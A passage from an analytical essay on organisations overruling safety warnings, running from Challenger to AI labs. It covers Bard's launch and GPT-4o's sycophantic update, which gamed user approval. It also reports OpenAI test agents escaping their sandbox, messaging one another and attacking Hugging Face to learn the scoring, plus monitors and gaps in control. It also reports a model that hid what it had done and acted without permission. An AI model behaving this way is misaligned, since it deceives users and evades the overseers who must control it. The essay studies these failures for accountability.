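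Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again until they saw that nobody was listening. The senior manager, Jerald Mason, said they had to make a management decision. He told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch without polling the engineers.

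They acknowledged in their written recommendation that the O-rings would be about 20°F colder than on any earlier flight. They argued that the temperature data were inconclusive, that the first ring could lose three times as much material as it had in the worst earlier case and still seal, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so another manager signed it in Utah.

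Before earlier flights, NASA had expected contractors to show that their equipment was ready. Boisjoly testified that on this call the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund also said that he and his colleagues had to prove this, and that they changed their advice when they could not prove the rocket would fail.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the side that has to prove its case loses. Suppose the tests and earlier flights suggested a 10% risk that the joint would fail. Neither the engineers nor the managers could have proved what it would do, so NASA would launch if it required proof of danger and wait if it required proof of safety. By the limit worked out earlier, a 10% risk of losing seven lives and a shuttle would have been far too high to accept in order to save a few days. Rush had also asked Stanley for proof of danger when he wrote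 that one experience could not settle whether the hull was sound.

Marshall's managers did not tell the officials with the final say over the launch that Thiokol's engineers had objected. The Commission thought those officials would probably have waited if they had known. Challenger took off the next morning at 36°F. Hot gas burned through a joint in the right-hand rocket, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

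### Normal risk or a deliberate gamble

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their own engineers "to accommodate a major customer", and it described heavy pressure on NASA to keep to an ambitious flight schedule. Many people took this to mean that managers knew the danger and risked the astronauts' lives to stay on schedule.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with a similar suspicion, but abandoned it after years of studying NASA's records and interviewing people involved. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argues that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept damage that the design did not allow for, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. Each time, engineers found a sign of danger, acknowledged the added risk, analysed it and formally accepted it. After the shuttle flew safely, they used the accepted damage as the standard for judging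 the next flight.

Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, eroding about a twentieth of an inch of a ring just over a quarter of an inch thick. The rings were not designed to erode, but engineers calculated that one could lose more than that and still seal, and NASA kept flying. When damage became common in 1984, the engineers accepted it on similar grounds. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned through the first ring in one joint and damaged the second. Mulloy imposed a formal restriction on launches because of the problem, then waived it before each later flight. Vaughan found that the waivers followed NASA's procedures, although they look like evidence of a cover-up.

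Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, had already criticised the reasoning behind these decisions. When a ring eroded a third of the way to failure, NASA said it had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so erosion showed that something was wrong and not fully understood. He compared continuing to fly to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is little evidence that the next will be safe.

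Vaughan's account explains the years before the accident better than the idea of a deliberate gamble does. Managers recorded the damage openly, and engineers helped write the arguments for accepting it. A manager who expected a disaster would also have had little reason to launch, since a delay would have harmed his career far less than an explosion.

She extends the same explanation to the teleconference. NASA's culture required engineers to support a recommendation with numbers. Thiokol's engineers could not, and managers who rejected a poorly supported argument thought they were following the rules. This explanation is less convincing for the last night than for the earlier years, because accepting familiar damage does not explain why the engineers now had to prove that a launch was dangerous. The people who knew the joint best had also told the managers that this launch went beyond anything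 they had tested in flight. Boisjoly, who had warned in a 1985 memo that the joint could cause loss of life, blamed pressure from the customer.

The two explanations may also overlap, since managers who sincerely believed the joint would probably hold could still have taken an indefensible risk.

Risk became normal at OceanGate too. According to the contractor who questioned the bang, Rush said that deep-sea vehicles simply make a lot of noise. Titan's support team had lost contact with the submersible so often on earlier dives that they did not at first treat the silence on its last dive as an emergency.

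### With and without a founder

The managers who overruled engineers at NASA and Thiokol were not founders committed to an unpopular idea. Mulloy was defending an established programme, and the engineers were asking to depart from its usual practice. Removing a headstrong founder from an AI lab would therefore not ensure that its safety staff got a fair hearing. Two accidents are also too few to show whether founders or bureaucracies overrule correct warnings more often.

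Thiokol's experts were still in their jobs on the night before the launch, and they told the managers what they feared. At OceanGate, Rush's conviction had led him to spend years driving out people who disagreed with him, including some who could have shown him he was wrong. By dive 80, nobody on the expedition could interpret the strain readings.

In both cases, an engineer's refusal could stop a launch. NASA's Hardy would not have launched against Thiokol's advice, so the engineers' objection blocked the launch until Thiokol's managers withdrew it. OceanGate's first engineering director blocked the 2019 Titanic expedition by refusing to approve it. By the 2023 season, Rush had left that position unfilled.

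## Testers overruled at Google and OpenAI

AI companies ask staff to test new chatbots before release, and some object to what they find. Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023 although its own reviewers reportedly thought it was not ready. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 although some expert testers felt something was wrong. None of these testers could block a release, whereas Thiokol's engineers could hold up a shuttle launch until their managers overruled them.

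### Google's launch of Bard

Google did much of the research behind modern chatbots but had been slow to offer one to the public. Employees said this was partly because of ethical concerns. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red". According to employees, the leaders decided that people might forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an "experiment".

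*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023) presents Bloomberg's reporting, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. Shortly before launching Bard, Google asked employees to try it. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably get someone seriously injured or killed. In February an employee posted a note that read "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

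Members of Google's responsible innovation team, which checked products against the company's AI principles, also warned in a formal risk evaluation that Bard could cause harm and was not ready. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Jen Gennai, who led the team, overruled the evaluation. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

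An anonymous former employee, however, alleges in Fox Business' *Former Google employee* that Gennai edited the reviewers' responses before the product went to the leadership. Google replied that these were one person's old claims and misrepresented how it launches products. One anonymous source is not enough to settle which account is right. In Gennai's account, the senior leaders knew about the objection and overruled it, but if the former employee is right, they may have decided without hearing it in full, like the NASA officials who never learned that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

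Google had also lowered its standards before the review. It scored products' readiness in several categories, and in December 2022 Gennai told her team that some compromises might be necessary. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but she suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

ChatGPT's success gave Google a reason to accept more risk, because Google now stood to lose more by waiting. In the rule worked out earlier, this raises G and therefore the limit. However, much of the gain from launching sooner went to Google, while a diver who followed Bard's advice would be the one harmed.

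The testers were right that Bard gave false answers, but it is less clear that Google should have delayed the launch. Some employees thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Bloomberg's story, published a month after the launch, does not describe anyone being harmed by Bard's advice. People could also get false answers from ChatGPT, so a delay would have prevented only some of the harm.

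Competition, rather than contrarian conviction, explains this launch. Google was following a rival into a popular market, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was a hired manager. Some Google staff, however, shared the startup belief in releasing products early.

Staff who worked on ethics told Bloomberg it had become futile to speak up. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in those teams. If the staff were right, fewer objections to Google's next product would not have meant that it was better.

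Google later disbanded the responsible innovation team and moved its work to its compliance and trust-and-safety teams. The former employee told Fox Business that reviewers then began asking what a model might cost Google rather than how it might affect users. Google disputes this too. In February 2024, after a backlash against images of people made by Gemini, Bard's successor, a senior vice-president promised that Google would test the feature extensively before turning it back on. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, released an AI safety framework in July 2026, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). It is unclear whether a reviewer's objection could now stop a launch at Google.

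### The one-week test of GPT-4o

A year after Bard, OpenAI faced complaints that it had rushed the launch of GPT-4o. The company had recently adopted its Preparedness Framework, rules for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, such as by assisting with a biological weapon. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply the framework, and OpenAI's leaders had scheduled the model's launch for May 2024.

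That July, The Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints. Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post.

OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team said that one week was enough to finish the tests. In April, he had agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. In an update on its safety practices, OpenAI wrote that more than 70 outside experts had helped to assess the model's risks.

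The fallback plan is a good answer to the complaint about the party, because it let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed. But the plan could help only if the testers recognised a problem within the week, and OpenAI had warned the advisers who reviewed the results that they would have little time. The employees objected to the schedule and expected the model to pass. Nobody in the Post's story says the tests overlooked a catastrophic danger.

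OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, and the team member recalled the staff saying, "Let's not do it again." But Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a Financial Times report from 10 April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Two weeks after that report, OpenAI released the update that its testers had doubts about.

### An update that flattered users

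The fault in the April update was sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear to win their approval. More time for catastrophe tests would probably not have exposed it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explains how it happened.

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good responses. The model then writes answers to many prompts, and OpenAI scores them and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. Each score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to favour answers that agree with them.

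OpenAI thinks that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. To see how that can happen, suppose (with invented numbers) that the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while other signals give them 5 and 9. If one change gives the other signals 25% of the weight, the frank answer still wins by 7.25 to 6. A second change of the same size would look just as harmless if tested alone, but the two together raise the other signals' share to 50%, and the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5.

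OpenAI then checked the updated model, known internally as HH, in several ways. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Some of them described how HH did on the checks. The table combines their account with OpenAI's.

| Check before launch | What it covered | Result for the update |
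|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions testing maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Among the best of many candidate versions |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users who got the new version | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
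| Expert testing | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged its behaviour | Some felt it was slightly off |

OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in the tests it used to decide whether a model could launch, even though its published rules for its models included avoiding it. Anthropic, a rival lab, had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had tests for some other kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, but used them mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

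The A/B test was also a poor check for flattery. OpenAI had relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to judge it. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better on such a test.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It went ahead because users in the A/B test had liked the model, and completed the release on Friday 25 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Simon Willison (2025), an independent software developer, says the biggest mistake was that OpenAI trusted automated tests and A/B results over its experts.

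Users complained almost at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law also lists a report that the chatbot endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. Four days later, OpenAI wrote that the decision to launch had been "the wrong call".

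### How clear the warning was

OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A manager who heard only that the model felt "slightly off" would not have known what to look for.

Employees gave the Times a more damaging account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH was too inclined to prolong conversations and validated users too lavishly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this account is right, at least some testers had identified the fault before the launch.

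Both accounts could be partly true, because the team might have discussed flattery on Slack without including it in its formal test results. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Another sign came in March, when Altman received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. He forwarded them to a few senior staff and asked them to look into it.

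OpenAI should have given even a vague warning some weight. Suppose one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and that users in A/B tests like 90% of the sycophantic updates and 60% of the sound ones. A good A/B result then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 14%, because users like flattery. Suppose also that expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates but only 20% of sound ones. If they feel uneasy about an update that did well in the A/B test, the chance rises to 33%. By the earlier rule, OpenAI should then launch without further checks only if the harm from a sycophantic update would be less than twice the gain from not waiting.

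These numbers are also invented. To calculate real ones, OpenAI would have needed a record of its testers' past doubts. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If testers had felt uneasy about all five and only one had turned out badly, their unease would have been a poor guide to which updates would turn out badly. OpenAI has not published such a record.

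OpenAI could also have delayed the update for a few days while the testers collected examples of what bothered them. Staff could then have checked the testers' impression by counting how often the old and new versions praised a bad idea. The delay would have caused little disruption, because the update was routine and OpenAI had not announced it in advance.

As with the decision to launch Challenger, the people who had doubts could not quantify them. OpenAI's numbers mostly measured whether users liked the model, but the testers were worried about how it behaved.

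OpenAI's update does not look like a case of a founder refusing to listen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw it, and neither account shows that Altman knew about the testers' doubts before he praised the new version's "intelligence and personality" online. OpenAI also followed its data, as Altman's rule about conviction recommends. A leader would have needed some of the contrarian conviction that startup culture admires to back the testers against that data.

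### How much the rollback fixed

The quick reversal supports OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. Within two days users had exposed a fault that months of work and several kinds of test had missed, and the company withdrew the update. If the only harm was a few days of annoying compliments, launching may have been a reasonable risk.

But restoring the old version did not remove the problem. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version that OpenAI restored was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The March version remained the default until August.

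User complaints also do not reliably reveal this kind of fault. People who noticed the flattery made fun of it, but people who believe a chatbot's praise have little reason to complain. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, and they were not confined to the four days of the April update. But they suggest that the possible harm was much greater than annoyance. David Robinson later said that trial and error guarantees "periodic failures", and the danger is that those failures could do harm this serious.

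### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. A tester's impression is a qualitative signal, so in principle a similar warning could now stop a release.

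OpenAI did start testing for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes safety tests for GPT-4o's replacement, reports that OpenAI trained the new model against sycophancy and scored it on conversations like those in real use. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and Georgetown Law had noted a week earlier that OpenAI had not arranged for outsiders to verify its fixes.

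OpenAI also looked for faults its testers had not thought of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 paper by the company's researchers, describes having an unreleased model continue real past conversations, then searching its answers for new kinds of misbehaviour. This could help with the weakness the April update exposed, because staff don't have to write separate questions for every fault they can imagine, though someone still has to recognise the misbehaviour in the answers.

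The testers' position is harder to judge. Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality* reports that in August 2025 OpenAI moved the Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers, into the larger group that trains models after their initial training. The move may let the team correct problems earlier, but the team reports to the head of the group whose work it may need to criticise. Commercial pressure also continued. That October, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

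The best evidence that OpenAI kept its promise came in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new tests of a model's behaviour that can block its use even inside the company. Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other faults, as a reason to stop a launch, so it kept that part of the promise in at least one important case. It is less clear whether OpenAI would stop a launch because of testers' impressions alone if every measurement looked good.

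### What the lawsuits allege

In November 2025, lawyers filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to the Japanese site 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), which summarized an Associated Press report. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

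The Post's story about the May 2024 launch supports only a less serious claim than this one. The employees in that story complained about rushed tests for catastrophic risks and did not mention flattery. The reported Slack channel is more relevant to the plaintiffs' claim, but it concerned an update released almost a year later.

State governments have since made similar claims. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that they "ignored internal and external safety warnings" (Kampmark, 2026, *Defective Products*). Eight more states sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these states accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next without enough safety testing, and treat the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. The states also emphasise risks to children.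 A month before they sued, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra applied age-appropriate safety limits more consistently for users under 18.

OpenAI's account of the April update suggests that it made a mistake in combining reward signals, not that it planned to make users dependent. But the company also counted daily return visits as a success when it chose HH, so it was at least selecting for a result that flattery can produce. If the cases reach trial, the Model Behavior team's messages could show how clearly its members described the fault and who read their warnings before the launch.

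## Security warnings at OpenAI before the 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Agents are programs that carry out tasks with many steps and little human direction. Months before the break-in, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Other staff had complained about security for years, but mostly about how easily outsiders could steal the company's secrets.

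The testers of Bard and GPT-4o had doubts about products that people were going to use. In the 2026 break-in, the harm came from a test, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most independent account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from another safety organisation, Redwood Research. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a set of security problems, in an environment designed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Some of the problems were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that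 they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises a Hugging Face statement that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

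METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. The team mostly studied what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, and did not examine the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. Information about what staff and executives knew beforehand comes from OpenAI and the press.

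### The two employees' emails

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests of their abilities, the New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 in an article republished by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no safeguards.

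Reporters saw the employees' messages, so the account of what the warning covered does not depend on memory. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes only from the two employees, whom the Times did not name. It is unclear from the article whether reporters also saw the executives' reply in writing.

If the Times's account of the executives' reply is right, they heard the two employees' objection, gave a reason for rejecting it and went ahead. That would mean they overruled the employees, though the Times says they ignored them.

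As the Times describes them, the emails identified a missing safeguard, though they did not predict that agents would attack another company. OpenAI had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes down as it works and alert staff to signs of misbehaviour. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it used these monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

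That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the break-in, when it knew what to look for. The monitors it had when the employees wrote might have caught less.

OpenAI had a good reason to remove some safeguards during these tests. The tests measured how well a model could hack, and the protections in ChatGPT would have hidden part of that ability. But a monitor only watches the model, so OpenAI could have used one without changing the result.

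Monitoring would still have taken time and computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that setting up the monitors would have delayed testing by one week, while a serious incident would delay it by ten. Even if OpenAI counted only its own lost time, the monitors would have been worth the delay if they had more than a 10% chance of preventing an incident. After the break-in, OpenAI faced the kind of delays executives had wanted to avoid when it paused some training of its latest models and put its largest planned training run on hold.

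### Signs of trouble from May to July

OpenAI also had warnings from its own systems. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
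| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents in a hacking test, who were also leaving one another messages | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found an unauthorised takeover of an internal service | OpenAI shut the service down, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

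Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again by 8 July, the day after testing resumed. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, about a week before OpenAI noticed.

The 27 June alert was the best chance to prevent the break-in. On-call staff knew that agents meant to work alone were communicating with each other and probing OpenAI's network. But OpenAI says that when the internal service failed a week later, the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They treated the failure as a security hole. If they had connected the three events, they would have seen that models were repeatedly working around their restrictions.

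Different people held different facts, as in the hidden-profile experiments. This could have happened even if every manager had wanted to hear bad news. The June warning led to no change, so OpenAI ignored it by the definitions used earlier. It is harder to judge whether the on-call staff were careless without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. Its blog post says that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while its technical report says only that they "could have".

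### Complaints about company secrets

Reuters reported on 4 November that staff had raised security concerns even before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The report, which AsiaOne republished as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), relies mainly on five unnamed people. They said employees had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

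These employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal OpenAI's technology fairly easily. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared store, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, which other companies run. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the shared store does not contain its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

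In October, federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Former employees told Reuters they were not surprised. If the charges are true, they support the complaint that OpenAI let its staff see too much internal information.

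But none of the four years of complaints reported by Reuters predicted the break-in. The employees feared that people would get at OpenAI's information, whereas in July OpenAI's agents got out and attacked someone else. A lab could guard its code perfectly and still not notice what its models were doing. The two problems overlap, though, because both a spy and an agent can more easily misuse a network that gives broad access to everyone on it.

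The Times article also covers both problems. A fuller Chinese version, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), reports that employees had raised concerns for months about how models were tested, including poor monitoring. In messages that reporters saw, staff also asked whether the software OpenAI used for everyday security had vulnerabilities. The two employees said the company either dismissed such questions or acted too slowly.

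Outside researchers, who gave their names, described a similar reception. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had used one of Anthropic's models to find a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, replied in a shared Slack channel with a scornful message, which the Times saw. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. Patrick Wardle of the foundation said that OpenAI did nothing with the report until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded promptly.

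Wardle's report got attention because he knew whom to call. A junior employee with a worry about a model may not have that advantage.

### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognises that it needs to move faster. Another spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI is among the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in security. Neither spokesperson explained in these statements why executives turned down the two employees.

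One of Reuters' sources said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers in August to improve the company's security infrastructure. OpenAI has confirmed that it moved staff to security and safety but has not said how many. The work may address earlier complaints about secrets as much as the newer ones about models.

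Other changes directly address the employees' warning. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model uses tools in training or tests, if that model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the break-in. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

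The new 30-minute rule requires staff to have a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they apparently needed a reason to stop the test, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a launch was dangerous. The rule will stop some harmless tests, and a company in a hurry may be tempted to dismiss alerts too quickly.

In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases that nobody had noticed. This time the company paused training of its most advanced models, and days later it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

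### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A nonprofit had sued in September, alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

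California also says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times. According to Xinhua, the complaint says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The total does not show how serious the others were, and California accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to target it alone for a problem that all the major AI labs had found. In its statement, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company also pointed to its technical report, its work with independent investigators and its stronger safeguards.

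The two sides disagree about how OpenAI found out. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's August reports say that its own alert on 19 July led it to the agents, and that it then contacted Hugging Face.

Some people who study AI risk professionally did not expect an attack like this. One of METR's investigators called the incident "absolutely wild" in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If the attack surprised her, OpenAI's executives could reasonably have failed to imagine hundreds of agents working together against another company.

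Nobody needed to foresee the whole attack to see that the tests were risky. When the two employees wrote, there was a general danger that a capable model might do something harmful while nobody was watching. By 5 July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet, communicate when they were supposed to work alone, and cause an outage. California's case is therefore strongest on the decision to resume testing on 7 July without the monitors. In OpenAI's defence, it had blocked the routes it knew about, and the agents then found a previously unknown flaw.

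### Similar incidents at other labs

凤凰网 reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that advanced models escaped their test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. In November, several nonprofits sued the three companies, along with OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that another got past a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia.

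The Times found more known cases at OpenAI than at any other lab, including about a dozen in which its systems broke into organisations or tried to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now runs a research nonprofit, told the paper that OpenAI's safeguards seemed very poor and its training sloppy, but that other AI companies were not much better. The count may be higher because OpenAI had worse controls, because it searched harder, or because reporters and prosecutors looked there first.

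### Conviction, competition or growth

There is little evidence that a founder heard the warning and thought it was wrong, as we would expect if founder conviction caused the failure. Employees told the Times that Altman was not deeply involved in security, and that Stuckey and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and one of its founders, made many of the daily decisions. The article does not say whether Brockman saw the two emails. The reported reply was only that the tests could not wait, not that the monitoring was good enough, and an executive can give that answer without any contrarian belief.

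The incidents at other labs are not evidence that founder leadership is the cause either, because they happened at Google, which is not founder-led, as well as at Meta and Anthropic, which are. We cannot say whether founder-led labs have more of these incidents without knowing how many tests each lab ran and how carefully it looked for escapes.

Competition explains the reported reply better. The executives cited a release date, and Reuters' sources had a similar impression of management's priorities. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". His opinion deserves some weight because he gave his name and had worked there. However, he was writing about AI leaders in general, and about protecting AI technology from hostile countries rather than monitoring models.

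Competition also explains the break-in less well than it explains the emails. OpenAI did not plan to release the model that led the attack, so no launch of that model depended on the test. Pressure to release other models may still have left staff too little time to extend the monitors to internal research.

The best explanation for the missed signs between May and July is that OpenAI grew faster than its controls. It had built monitors but had not extended them to every dangerous test. One team saw the agents communicating and another handled the outage. The rules on who could stop a test were unclear enough that OpenAI has since rewritten them. Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in describing the failure as a gap in its procedures rather than a choice by its executives. But its admission that staff had seen the agents misbehaving in May is credible because it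 embarrasses the company.

Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, combined the last two explanations. He told the Times that OpenAI's security was what one would expect of a lab that had grown remarkably fast in four years while concentrating on beating its rivals. Growth may explain why nobody had extended the monitors at first, but not the decision to leave the problem alone after two employees had pointed it out.

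## Safety staff who resigned or were dismissed

An employee whose warning changes nothing can repeat it, drop it or leave. Several senior safety staff have left OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and OpenAI dismissed three more around the start of October 2026. A lab that loses such people loses their knowledge of its models and their disagreement. In the hidden-profile experiments, disagreement improved a group's decision even when the dissenter was wrong. The remaining staff also judge the lab by how their colleagues left.

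### Jan Leike and the departures of 2024

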